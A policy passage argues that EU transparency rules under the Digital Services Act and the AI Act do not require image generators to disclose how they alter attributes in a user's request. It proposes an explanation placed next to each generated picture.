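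If a platform offers several ways of ordering a list, Article 27 also requires a control for switching between them, directly accessible from the part of the interface that shows the list. Article 27 doesn't require platforms to offer a choice, but Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to provide at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user.

Neither article seems to cover an image generator that makes a picture for one person. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and distributes it to the public, and a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises information. A generator creates a new picture and shows it only to the user. If the user then posts an inaccurate picture of a pope on a social network, the network has to explain how it chooses posts for people's feeds, but nobody has to explain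 why the generator depicted the pope as a woman.

The EU's AI Act covers generators but requires other kinds of information. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic images so that software can detect them. Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents, including the main design choices, for regulators and to give some information to companies that build on the models. Neither article gives the person who typed "a pope" a right to learn that the system changed the request.

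Lawmakers could adapt Article 27 to require the maker of a generator to explain which attributes the generator varies, the intended mix, and how the generator determines whether a request has already specified an attribute. Few people will have read the terms and conditions before they get a wrong picture, so it would be better to put this explanation next to the picture, just as Article 27 requires controls to be next to the list they affect.
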